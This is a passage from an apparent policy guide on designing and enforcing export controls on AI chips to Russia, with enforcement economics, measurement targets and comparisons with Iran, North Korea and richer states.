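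China also retaliated against the next round of EU sanctions on Russia, which affected 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. On 24 July it put 14 European organisations on its export control list (Xu, 2026, *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list*). In November the EU removed one Chinese company, Yusha Group, from its own list. Beijing welcomed the removal and said it was considering requests from European companies to come off the Chinese list (Xinhua, 2026, *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list*). Neither side announced a trade of delistings, but this looks like the start of one.

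Sanctions on accelerator dealers are much less disruptive. European factories don't depend on Hong Kong companies that resell Nvidia servers, so officials can list those resellers quickly and save the careful survey for companies like Yangjie. If a domestic industry asks for an exemption within weeks of a listing, officials probably didn't ask the right questions beforehand.

#### Two objections about China

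Critics say that controls push Russia into a Chinese technology bloc, and they are partly right. Sberbank sought chips from China because it couldn't buy American ones, and the United States can't cut off spare parts for a Huawei cluster. But the war and the financial sanctions have also done much to push Russia toward China, and China has been slow to help. The objection will become stronger if Huawei ever has chips to spare.

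The other objection is that controls speed up China's chip industry. Controls can speed up a policy that already exists, so the standard reply, that Beijing announced its goal of self-sufficiency in 2015, years before the controls, doesn't refute the objection. ByteDance would surely have ordered fewer Ascend chips if Nvidia's best ones had been freely available.

However, that objection applies to controls on China. Russia's entire accelerator market was worth about $750 million in 2025, including gaming cards, while ByteDance alone planned to spend $5.6 billion with Huawei. Losing or gaining Russia as a customer makes very little difference to how fast China's chip industry grows.

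The neighbour's licence should require the servers to come straight from the manufacturer, so that no Hong Kong dealer handles them. The official should also find out what the neighbour would buy if the licence were refused. If it would buy Chinese Ascend chips instead, refusal would give up the chance to inspect the data centre and do little to keep Russian tenants out of it.

### Step 6: pay for enforcement and bring allies along

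The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for what it has to do. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and roughly a dozen officers stationed abroad to check where exports ended up. Megaspeed spent 24 times that budget on Nvidia servers.

An official designing controls can spend money on inspectors, customs data and analysts, or prosecutions. Prosecutions frighten people within reach of the courts. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. The best-known case involving Russia, the Luminor case in Finland, is much smaller.

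A dealer will smuggle a server to Russia if the profit is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If the profit is $200,000 and the chance is 2 percent, the penalty must exceed $10 million to deter him. If inspectors raise the chance to 10 percent, it only has to exceed $2 million. For a dealer in Shenzhen whom no American court can reach, the penalty may be only the cost of registering a new company, so spending on prosecutors won't help much there. Giving Nvidia's distributors data that lets them refuse the order will help more.

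The government needs its own copy of the serial numbers and location data, rather than leaving this work to Nvidia. Nvidia knows its customers better than any government does. It is hiring a chief compliance officer and keeps visiting customers' sites after delivery. In Southeast Asia it has made monitoring a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But it also makes money from every sale, and Megaspeed became an official partner remarkably quickly. Nvidia hasn't said whether it will share location data outside audits.

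Allies can accidentally undo these controls when their rules differ. The EU has banned renting GPUs to any Russian company, while the new American rule starts at 760 H100s, so a Russian customer will look for an operator outside Europe. A shift in trade to another country soon after a rule changes is a sign of such a gap. The MATCH Act, one of the bills in Congress that Scott approved, is a possible remedy. It would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. Such a deadline lets allies protect their own companies but prevents them from delaying indefinitely.

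When one of Russia's neighbours applies to import chips, a fee on the order could pay for enforcement. A fee of half a percent on a $200 million order would raise $1 million, enough for several audits a year and someone to read the customer lists.

### Step 7: fix the measures and a review date in advance

The GAO found that the American sanctions on Russia lacked targets, and without targets any result can look like success. The targets below are only examples for an official who wants to limit the training and serving of large models.

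| Measure | Late 2026 | Possible target for December 2027 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an AI server in Russia, compared with a neighbour | Roughly double | At least 75 percent higher | Sellers may quote prices for machines they don't have |
| Delivery time | About six months | At least six months | A worldwide shortage also lengthens it |
| Largest known Russian training cluster | Probably 1,000 to 2,000 H100s' worth | Below 3,000 | Companies keep it secret, so analysts must work back from published models |

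Comparing the Russian price with a neighbour's removes most of the effect of the world market. If a memory shortage doubles both prices, Russia's percentage premium stays the same. Delivery times should be compared in the same way, since a six-month wait in Russia is little evidence that sanctions cause delays if buyers in Almaty wait five months.

The measures are more informative together. If the premium stays high while the largest cluster keeps growing, Russia is only paying more. If the premium falls and nobody builds a larger cluster, the obstacle is probably money, electricity or drones. The number of companies on a sanctions list shouldn't be a measure, because officials can always raise it by listing shell companies that have already closed.

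A review date forces officials to reexamine a control. For Russia, the review should come after about a year, since new chips and new open-weight models can change the picture that quickly. Officials should then have to justify keeping the control as well as dropping it. Another bill that Scott approved, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months or more, which would at least give Congress a natural date to ask what the ban achieved.

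The official can apply the same logic to the neighbour's deliveries. Releasing a third of the servers at once would provide 100 servers, equivalent to 1,800 H100s, about as many as Sberbank would need to train GigaChat 4 in three months. A first batch of 40, equivalent to 720 H100s, is safer. The rest could follow after two clean audits.

With those conditions, the official should probably approve. If there is a 5 percent chance that Russia ends up using the whole cluster, the expected loss is 270 H100s, a small part of what Russia probably imports in a year. Refusal would avoid that loss, but the United States would probably lose its influence over the neighbour's next data centre. The 5 percent is a guess, and at 50 percent the answer would be different.

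### Iran, North Korea and richer states

Like Russia, Iran has long experience of evading sanctions and builds drones from imported parts, so the advice about small modules applies almost unchanged. But its economy is less than a quarter the size of Russia's, and it has no company like Sberbank or Yandex. A lack of money and engineers would probably stop Iran from building a large language model before a lack of chips did.

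North Korea is even poorer, but its hackers steal enough to buy chips in bulk. The FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, which would buy 48,000 accelerators at the lowest Chinese black-market price. The country would struggle to power and repair them at home, and a large shipment would be noticeable because it imports so little. Renting chips abroad under false names would make more sense, so customer checks matter far more than cargo checks in North Korea's case.

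A richer state is the hardest case to predict. In Russia, the ban is one of several obstacles to a frontier model, but in a rich country with plenty of electricity it might be the only one. The control would then be more valuable than it is against Russia, but also harder to enforce. The Chinese networks could place orders worth billions, and a rich state can offer smugglers orders as large. The official would have to rely on things that money can't easily hide, such as the power supply of a hundred-megawatt site, and should expect serious retaliation.

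Russia is a special case mainly because, within months of the chip ban, its banks also lost access to much of the world's financial system, its suppliers left, and many of its engineers emigrated. A government that imposed only a chip ban on a country at peace whose banks still had that access should expect much more smuggling than Russia has managed. Russia also entered the war with several thousand data-centre accelerators and two companies that knew how to use them. The same shortage would have done far more damage to a country without either.
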